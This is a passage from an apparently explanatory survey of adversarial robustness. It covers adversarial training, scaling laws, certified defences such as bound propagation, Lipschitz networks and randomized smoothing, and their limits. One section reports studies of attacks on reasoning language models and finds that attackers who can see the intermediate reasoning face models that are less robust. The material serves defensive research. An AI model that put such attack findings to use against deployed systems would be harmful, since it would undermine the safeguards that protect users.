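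A good solution would guarantee robustness to the allowed attacks. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the inner maximum for an image is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the correct class gets more than half of the probability for every allowed input, so no allowed attack on that image can succeed.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a formula, so the worst-case losses of classifiers A and B are easy to calculate. The two had the same test accuracy, though an attacker could reverse every decision of A and none of B. Both give ordinary "yes" inputs a score $s$ of 0.5, so under the usual two-class loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, both have a loss of 0.47 and ordinary training does not favor either. Changes of up to 0.06 per feature can lower A's score to $-0.1$ but B's only to 0.44. The worst-case loss is therefore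 0.74 for A and 0.50 for B, so min-max training favors B.

### The training loop

Neural networks have no such formula, so adversarial training uses projected gradient descent for the inner problem:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Start from a random point in each image's perturbation set and attack the current model. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 units, with a limit of 8 units per pixel.
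3. Replace each image with its attacked version, keeping the correct label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, treating the attacked images as fixed data, and move the parameters a small step downhill.
5. Attack the updated model with the next batch, and so on.

Training against the worst allowed input takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the computation for a version with ten attack steps. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as 3 forward passes through the network. A training step in their version took as much as 27, and the attack steps accounted for 20 of those.

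The fourth step looks like a mistake. The attacked image depends on the parameters, so changing the parameters also changes which input is worst, and the gradient ignores that. Danskin's theorem explains why it can. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss when the attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$. If $g$ is smooth in $\theta$ and a single $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

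$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

The defender can compute the gradient of the worst-case loss by holding the worst input fixed and differentiating as usual. For example, suppose the loss is $g = \theta\delta$, where the defender sets $\theta$ and the attacker picks $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is then $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 2$, the attacker's best choice is $\delta^* = 1$. Holding $\delta$ at 1 and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives 1, which is the slope of $|\theta|$ at 2.

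The theorem applies only if the search finds the true maximum. If the search in this example had returned $\delta = -1$, the derivative would have been $-1$, and the descent step would have raised $\theta$ and increased the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks break the theorem's assumptions in two ways. The loss has kinks, which hardly matter because training almost never lands exactly on one. The more serious problem is that projected gradient descent finds local peaks, which may not be the true maximum. They reply that a local peak is the true maximum over some smaller region, so each step still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. That is a sensible reason to expect the method to work, but the step need not help against the attacker in the original problem.

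### Why the search leaves no proof

Let $\hat{x}$ be the input that the search finds. Then

$$\ell(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y).$$

Training pushes down the left-hand side, while the guarantee needs the right-hand side to be small.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the two sides are usually close. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The searches ended at many different peaks that were far apart but nearly the same height, and no run found an outlier. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, and compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with limited computing time. The conjecture has held up well, since even AutoAttack lowered their result by only a few points.

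The same paper shows what happens when the search is weak. The team trained one network design in three ways and attacked each version on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A defender who tested the second network only against the one-step attack it had trained on would have thought it almost perfect, but against a proper search it did worse than the network with no defence. It even did better on images altered by the one-step attack than on unaltered ones, because that attack uses the correct label to compute its change and makes such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognize them.

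Researchers have kept trying to fix one-step training because it takes much less computation, but it keeps collapsing, a failure now called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at a limit of 12 units per pixel, the basic one-step method kept 80% accuracy on unaltered images but had 0% under AutoAttack, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a strong fast method that otherwise collapses in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, a record for fast methods on that network. Four runs is a small sample, however, and even if the safeguard did nothing, all four would avoid collapse about 6% of the time.

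Even a perfect search for the allowed input with the highest loss can miss inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose there are three classes. On one allowed input, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so it answers correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 1.08. On another, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so it errs with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximizes the loss would choose the first input and fail to cause an error. For this reason, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that adversarial training should be a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker seeks errors directly while the defender still minimizes the loss. Adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on images that the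 model hasn't seen.

### The scores since 2017

For its time, 45.8% was a remarkable result, and Mądry and colleagues thought that robust networks "may be within current reach". As of December 2026, RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 model in 79th place, at the 44.04% that AutoAttack left it. These are the best models on three standard tests:

| Data and limit per pixel | Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
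|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 units | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 units | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4 units | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes instead of ten, and RobustBench takes its leading CIFAR-100 score from an attack outside AutoAttack. The ImageNet row comes from a comparison by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and deserves less trust than the other two because its score relies on AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds a processing step to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to raise the record to 75.28%, and Bunzel ranks it first there. An adaptive attack then lowered its score to 73.10%, below that of the network it was supposed to improve.

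In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues built the model that leads the CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard. They trained it on 500 million images, nearly all synthetic, compared with 50,000 training images in the original dataset, and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The top score rose by about thirty points in the years up to 2024, and no newer model has appeared on the leaderboard since. Although a child could classify the dataset's tiny photographs, attackers can still fool the best model on more than a quarter of them.

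### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

The robust network of 2017 was 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the same design with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated this gap for 186 models from RobustBench, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

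On unattacked images, the leading robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.68% accurate and the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate, so a defender who chooses the robust one gets about 13 times as many mistakes. The gap is smaller against ordinary WideResNets, which score 95% to 96%, but a defender doesn't have to use a WideResNet.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that better training can't always remove this loss of accuracy, because the data itself can cause it. They construct an example, given here with convenient numbers. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently with variance 1 and a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of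 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average is on the correct side of zero unless it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can move the average of the weak features from 0.02 to $-0.02$, which cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses them from 97.7% to 2.3%. The strong feature is always $1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.04 doesn't change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Ordinary training favors the weak features over the strong one, and a combination of both over either alone. The best combination is right 99.2% of the time without the attack and 9.8% of the time under it.

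No classifier can avoid this tradeoff between ordinary and robust accuracy. Consider an attacked input whose strong feature matches its label. The attacker has made its weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label, so it is indistinguishable from an ordinary input that has the opposite label and a strong feature that doesn't match. A classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. Inputs whose strong feature matches the label are 19 times as common as those whose strong feature doesn't (95% against 5%), so each point of ordinary accuracy the classifier gives up raises robust accuracy by at most 19 points. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

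The theorem shows that a trade-off *can* be unavoidable, but not whether it is for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in the standard image collections, pictures of different classes lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both robust and accurate, and that the fault is in the training methods. But a sample from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Any two of its inputs usually differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 features, far more than a shift of 0.04. A classifier could memorize such a sample robustly and still be subject to the theorem's trade-off on new inputs, so distances within a finite collection can't establish whether the trade-off is avoidable.

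The trade-off also depends on the perturbation set. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.005, the combined classifier keeps 97.7% accuracy under attack and beats the strong feature both with and without an attack, so the trade-off disappears. Bunzel likewise finds a smaller average drop in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.5 points instead of 7.6, when the threat model limits the overall size of the change to a fairly mild level. When training data are scarce, adversarial training can even improve ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found this with a small sample of handwritten digits, because the attacked images served as extra data.

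### Whether scale closes the gap

Mądry and colleagues already saw that network size matters. Their smallest digit classifiers, when trained against a strong attack, learned to give the same answer for every image. Larger ones could separate whole perturbation sets instead of single points, which takes a more complicated boundary. The natural hope was that much larger networks would solve the robustness problem.

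Bartoldson and colleagues tested that hope with more than 230 training runs on CIFAR-10. They fitted the loss $L$ of an adversarially trained network as a function of its number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fit is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times larger, and halving the second takes about 20 times more data. Halving both takes about 370 times as much computation. The constant is a bigger obstacle. For a network with 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the first two terms are 0.06 and 0.14, while the constant is 0.48, so scaling can't remove most of the remaining loss. By the team's conversion from loss to accuracy, a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack,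 which is the limit even with infinite resources.

The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it, and a network with less than a third of the parameters beat it by a point with the same amount of compute. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, close to a billion times what their record model used.

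The estimate of human performance comes from three members of the team, who looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would get all the others right, average human accuracy is 90.46%, almost exactly where the curve flattens. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognizable object of the labelled class. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, for example because the attack had turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. With the invalid images removed, the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

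The match between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it looks. The team also fitted a second formula to its runs, with a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion then gives about 87%. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and they were tested on an attack that targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The finding about invalid images is more solid, and it shows that part of the missing robustness comes from a fault in the perturbation set. Some pictures within 8 units of a horse picture no longer show a horse, so a model that scored 100% on this test would wrongly call them horses.

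Even on valid images, the human estimate is 17 points above the model's score. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for the difference between people and networks in the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned at least 90% probability to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. A set that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to every image, which would explain why a small change to an image is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had far more than photographs do. The comparison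 with photographs isn't quite fair, because people would also call a slightly noisy cat a cat, and such images vary in far more than 20 directions. This objection applies less to the noise that a network confidently labels "cat".

Other studies of scale use easier tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size cut the success of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data by 3.2%. Some models with smaller, carefully selected training sets beat others with much more data. But the attacks were random noise, masked regions, image corruptions and changes of style, none of which searches for the worst input. As the arithmetic of the linear classifier showed, random changes reveal little about chosen ones. The results are encouraging for reliability in conditions such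 as bad weather, but they provide little evidence about robust accuracy.

### Computation at the time of use

A defender can also use more computation after training. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and the defender can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. There were important exceptions, where more reasoning did not help.

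Giving a model more inference-time compute is an attractive defense because the defender doesn't have to specify a perturbation set, which nobody knows how to do well for text. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker couldn't see the intermediate reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the reasoning may not be enough if the model uses tools while it reasons or if an attacker can extract the reasoning.

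Longer reasoning probably won't replace adversarial training either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, so already robust models gain the most. Its experiments fit that pattern. Less robust models also benefited when the attacker was limited to smaller changes, which keep attacked images closer to ordinary ones. If this is right, a defender needs some robustness from training before extra reasoning helps. Longer reasoning also lacks an equivalent of the min-max objective, which specifies what a perfect result would guarantee.

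### The choice of perturbation set

The main objection to adversarial training is that robustness to one perturbation set may not carry over to another, because the objective penalizes losses only inside $S(x)$.

The handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues shows how training can exploit the exact limit placed on an attacker. It kept 89.3% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each did little more than compare single pixels with a threshold. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white. An attacker limited to 0.3 can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 or darken a white one only to 0.7, so a threshold halfway between still separates them. Training produced this excellent solution to the stated problem without help. When the team tried to build the same features into a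 network by hand, an attack fooled it on every test image. But the solution depends on the limit being 0.3, and accuracy dropped sharply soon after the limit passed that value.

Defenders of the method can fairly answer that every guarantee has limits and this one's are at least explicit. If attackers have other options, developers can add them to the set of allowed inputs and retrain the model. This assumes that someone can list those options before an attacker uses them, and that a single model can learn to withstand several kinds of change at once.

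## The case for proof: certificates for altered inputs

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that a search can find, but a better search may find a higher one. Some researchers conclude that searching will never settle whether a model is robust. They want to prove a lower bound on how far the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's, across all allowed inputs. If that bound is positive, every attack within the threat model fails. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, present such proofs as an escape from the "cat-and-mouse game" of defences and attacks.

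No formula gives a neural network's lowest possible score, so the defender has to compute a bound on it, and more precise bounds take longer to compute.

### Passing intervals through a network

Bound propagation works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can take when the input may be anything in the perturbation set. A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to do by hand:

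$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2.$$

The ReLU function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network outputs "yes" when the score $s$ is positive. For the input $(0.6,\, 0.4)$, the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8. Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

1. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
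2. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference between 0 and 0.4. Neither range contains negative numbers, so ReLU changes nothing.
3. The score can't be lower than $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

The score is positive for every allowed input, so the defender has a certificate.

Now suppose the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. The sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference lies between $-0.3$ and 0.7, which ReLU turns into a range from 0 to 0.7. The lower bound on the score is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$, so the defender gets no certificate. Yet the true minimum is 0.3, so no attack of this size works. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. The first neuron is lowest when $x_1$ is 0.35 and the second is highest when $x_1$ is 0.85, but $x_1$ can't have both values at once.

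Convex relaxation is a more careful version that keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. When the difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ runs from $-0.3$ to $0.7$, ReLU never rises above the line $0.7z + 0.21$. Substituting that line for the second neuron gives

$$s \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.7(x_1 - x_2) - 0.21 \;=\; 0.3x_1 + 1.7x_2 - 0.21,$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 0.35$ and $x_2 = 0.15$, where it equals 0.15. That is still below the true minimum of 0.3, but it is positive, so the certificate is back.

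In a deep network the slack grows from layer to layer, so developers add a term to the training loss that favors tight bounds. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for this method on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8 units per value, a network trained on interval bounds is both correct and certified on 35.3% of the test images, which is its certified accuracy. Its accuracy under attack is 35.4%, so its robust accuracy on those images lies between the two figures. However, it is only 48.9% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 93.68% for the leading adversarially trained model. Less accuracy is lost when changes are limited to 2 units, where the best certified network in the list reaches 62.7% certified accuracy and 79.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

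### Exact verification and its cost

A bound-propagation method may fail to certify an input that is robust. An exact verifier either proves that no allowed change to the input alters the model's prediction or finds one that does.

In the two-neuron network, only the second neuron can switch between on and off when the inputs change by up to 0.25. This gives two cases, and the network is linear in each, so the minimum score is easy to find. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the score is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.3. If $x_1 < x_2$, the second neuron is zero and the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which is above 0.7. The minimum is therefore exactly 0.3.

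Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check, so 50 of them allow about $10^{15}$ combinations. Verifiers rule out many combinations early, but no known method avoids this exponential growth on every network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it probably has no fast general solution. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed exact methods in 2019, none had handled a network with more than about 100,000 activations, and the networks they could verify had to be trained in a way that limited what those networks could represent.

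### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to avoid the case-by-case work is to limit how strongly the whole network can react to any change. This approach usually measures a change $\delta$ by its overall size, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input:

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

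Suppose $F$ gives a score to each class and $y$ is the winner. An attacker has to close the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Lowering one score while raising another closes it fastest, at a rate of at most $\sqrt2 L$. The answer therefore can't change for any $\delta$ smaller than

$$r = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a single score, as in the two-neuron network, the radius is $|s|/L$. The first layer of that network stretches every change by $\sqrt2$, ReLU does not stretch changes, and the last layer stretches them by at most $\sqrt2$. Multiplying these factors gives $L \le 2$, so a score of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.4. In this case the radius is exact, because lowering $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0 brings the score to zero.

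The bound is so good because the first layer stretches all directions equally. An ordinary trained layer stretches some directions far more than others, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants assumes that the worst directions line up all the way through the network. The product can then be enormous, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the network's exact constant is NP-hard.

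A large gap between scores guarantees little robustness unless $L$ is small. On one CIFAR-10 image tested by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network favoured its answer by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image erased that gap. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, mostly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. For years these networks were small and did badly on large image datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Their optimizer keeps each weight matrix orthogonal as it updates it, apart from small numerical errors that they correct after each pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels,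 with plain shifts of the image's features. They proved that the only convolutions on a single channel that preserve distances exactly are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

On ImageNet, a standard large photograph dataset, their best certified accuracy is 22.4% at radius 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, and 41.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images, they certify 81.7% at radius 0.14 and classify 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. That is close to ordinary performance, but a change of 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each pixel value by only two thirds of a unit on the 0–255 scale.

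The attention layers in language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, because each input helps set the weights that multiply the others. Designers can substitute layers that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. Changes to text also need a different measure, such as the number of edits. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues have taken a first step by bounding how much each layer responds to edits, so that one pass through the network certifies its output against up to a certain number of them.

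### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far need to look inside the network. Randomised smoothing treats it as a black box. The defender starts from any classifier $f$ and builds a new classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

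Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud, and those of an attacked input $x+\delta$ form the same cloud shifted by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the two votes must be similar however erratic $f$ is.

To turn this into a radius, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible $f$. Suppose there are two classes and $f$ answers A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The attacker would like an $f$ that loses as many of those votes as possible when the cloud moves. Such an $f$ answers A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and B on the side the cloud is moving towards. Along the direction of $\delta$ the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. ($\Phi(z)$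 is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.) After the move, the share of votes for A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other $f$ with the same $p_A$ keeps at least as many votes. With more classes, and a share $p_B$ for the runner-up, the radius is

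$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Brau and colleagues derive the same formula from a Lipschitz bound. If $p(x)$ is the share of votes for a class, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any $f$. In smoothing, this constant comes from the noise rather than from the network's design, which sets the constant in an orthogonal network.

For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, the radius is $0.25 \times 4.65 = 1.16$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528} = 0.003$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three quarters of one step in 255. An attacker may instead concentrate the change on a few values, and a change of size 1.0 can move ten of them by 80 steps each.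 The usual limit for adversarial training on ImageNet, 4 steps for every value, permits changes of size up to 6.1, more than five times this radius.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence. Each certificate thus has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and an attacker can't raise that chance because it depends only on the defender's random draws. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for $p_A$ is 0.99993, so the radius is at most $3.8\sigma$. An attacker can still push the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains.

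The formula holds for the worst possible $f$, and real networks are usually not that bad, so smoothed classifiers often withstand changes much larger than their certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of this gap to the fact that the formula doesn't take into account the Lipschitz continuity of $f$.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Smoothing made certificates possible on ImageNet, which required networks too large for other methods at the time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

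The main weakness was that classifiers recognize noisy images poorly. In 2022 a team led by Nicholas Carlini put a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier to clean the images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images still differ from the ones the classifier learned from, because the diffusion model misjudges the noise. They used adversarial training to support a proof, searching for the noise that most misleads the classifier after cleaning and training the classifier on the resulting images.

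Choosing $\sigma$ is still awkward because a small value preserves accuracy but can't certify large radii, while a large value can certify larger radii but reduces accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second network to choose $\sigma$ for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so they smooth and certify the second network too. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their chances of error add up. They checked the theorems in the proof language Lean.

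| Method on ImageNet | Unaltered images | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 67% and 57% | 49% | 37% |
| Diffusion model, fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Diffusion model, $\sigma$ chosen per image, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| Diffusion model, classifier trained on the worst noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% |
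| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% |

(The 2019 classifiers used a different noise level for each radius, hence the two figures for unaltered images.)

The highest result, 74%, is also the least certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. The fixed-noise row comes from Sun and colleagues' comparison, and it beats their own method, which chooses the noise per image, at both radii. At radius 2.0 that fixed noise certifies nothing and their method certifies 17.0%, but a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 certifies 24.0%. Their method therefore gives one classifier that is decent at every radius they tested but not the best at any of them.

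Smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks, but it also takes much more computation. A Lipschitz certificate needs one pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing and 23 for their own version, even with only 10,000 noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports nearly a tenfold speed-up.

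### Guarantees over a population of inputs

A regulator or a buyer may care more about how often a system will fail than about any one image. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee about the failure rate. It fixes one attack, such as projected gradient descent with a given limit on the change, and lets the attacker pick the attack's settings $\lambda$, such as step size and number of steps, from a finite list $\Lambda$. The risk $R(\lambda)$ is the probability that the model gets a random input right but the attacked version wrong. The model is $(\alpha,\zeta)$-safe if it passes a test that a model with $\max_{\lambda} R(\lambda) > \alpha$ would pass with probability at most $\zeta$.

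The test runs the attack on a calibration set, a sample of labelled inputs not used in training. For each $\lambda$ it computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the true risk were above $\alpha$. The model passes if the largest p-value is at most $\zeta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, $\zeta$ is 5%, and the calibration set has 1,000 inputs. If the attack succeeds on 50 of them at the most damaging settings, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of at most $e^{-2 \times 1000 \times 0.05^2} = 0.007$, and the model passes. With 70 successes the bound is 0.17 and the model fails, even though 7% is below the 10% limit. Trying every setting would be slow, so Feng and colleagues use an optimization method that concentrates on the most harmful ones.

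A certificate for one input covers every change within its radius, whatever the method of attack. PROSAC's guarantee extends to untested inputs, but only against the named attack. If somebody invents a better attack, the guarantee remains true but is no longer useful. PROSAC is best understood as testing with a proper margin of error. Like robust accuracy, it averages over inputs, so it is poorly suited to spam filtering.

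Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, bound the probability that a model fails on new data under the worst allowed change to each data point. They begin with support vector regression, which fits a band around the data and predicts that new points will fall inside it. They define risk as the probability that at least one point in a region around a new data point falls outside the band. They bound this risk from above and below using only the training data, assuming only a mild smoothness condition on the distribution. The bounds hold for the full region even if training uses only a handful of altered copies of each example. The theory extends to other methods that learn by solving a similar optimization problem, a much narrower class than neural networks in general.

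Ordinary certificates can do the same for neural networks. If a defender tries to certify 500 random test images and finds that 60% are certified and correct, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the share for the whole population is within about six points of 60%. That result holds against every attack inside the radius. The obstacle is the amount of computation the certificates require. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation but have only marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs and may fail for a particular one.

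### Stable answers and right answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their first complaint is that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, as with the spam filter that passes every message. Researchers have the correct labels, so they can exclude stable mistakes when they calculate certified accuracy. The operator of a deployed system sees an answer and a radius but has no label to check the answer against.

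They also object that the input the operator certifies may already be an adversarial example. If an attacker has altered a picture of a horse so that the classifier calls it a truck, the altered picture can have a certificate for "truck". The radius then measures the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, which may well be the original picture of the horse.

The usual reply is that the proofs are correct but people misread them, and on this point the reply is strong. Suppose the original has a certified radius $r$ and the altered picture has a radius $r'$ for a different answer. All inputs within $r$ of the original get the first answer, and all inputs within $r'$ of the altered picture get the second. The two regions therefore can't overlap, so the attacker must have made a change of at least $r + r'$. If both radii are 1.16, the change was at least 2.32, and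 an attacker who respects the threat model can't make a change that large. So if an operator sees a radius larger than any change the attacker could have made, they know that no attack altered the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the model may have been wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant when the attacker is known to stay within the limit, but they argue that operators seldom know this.

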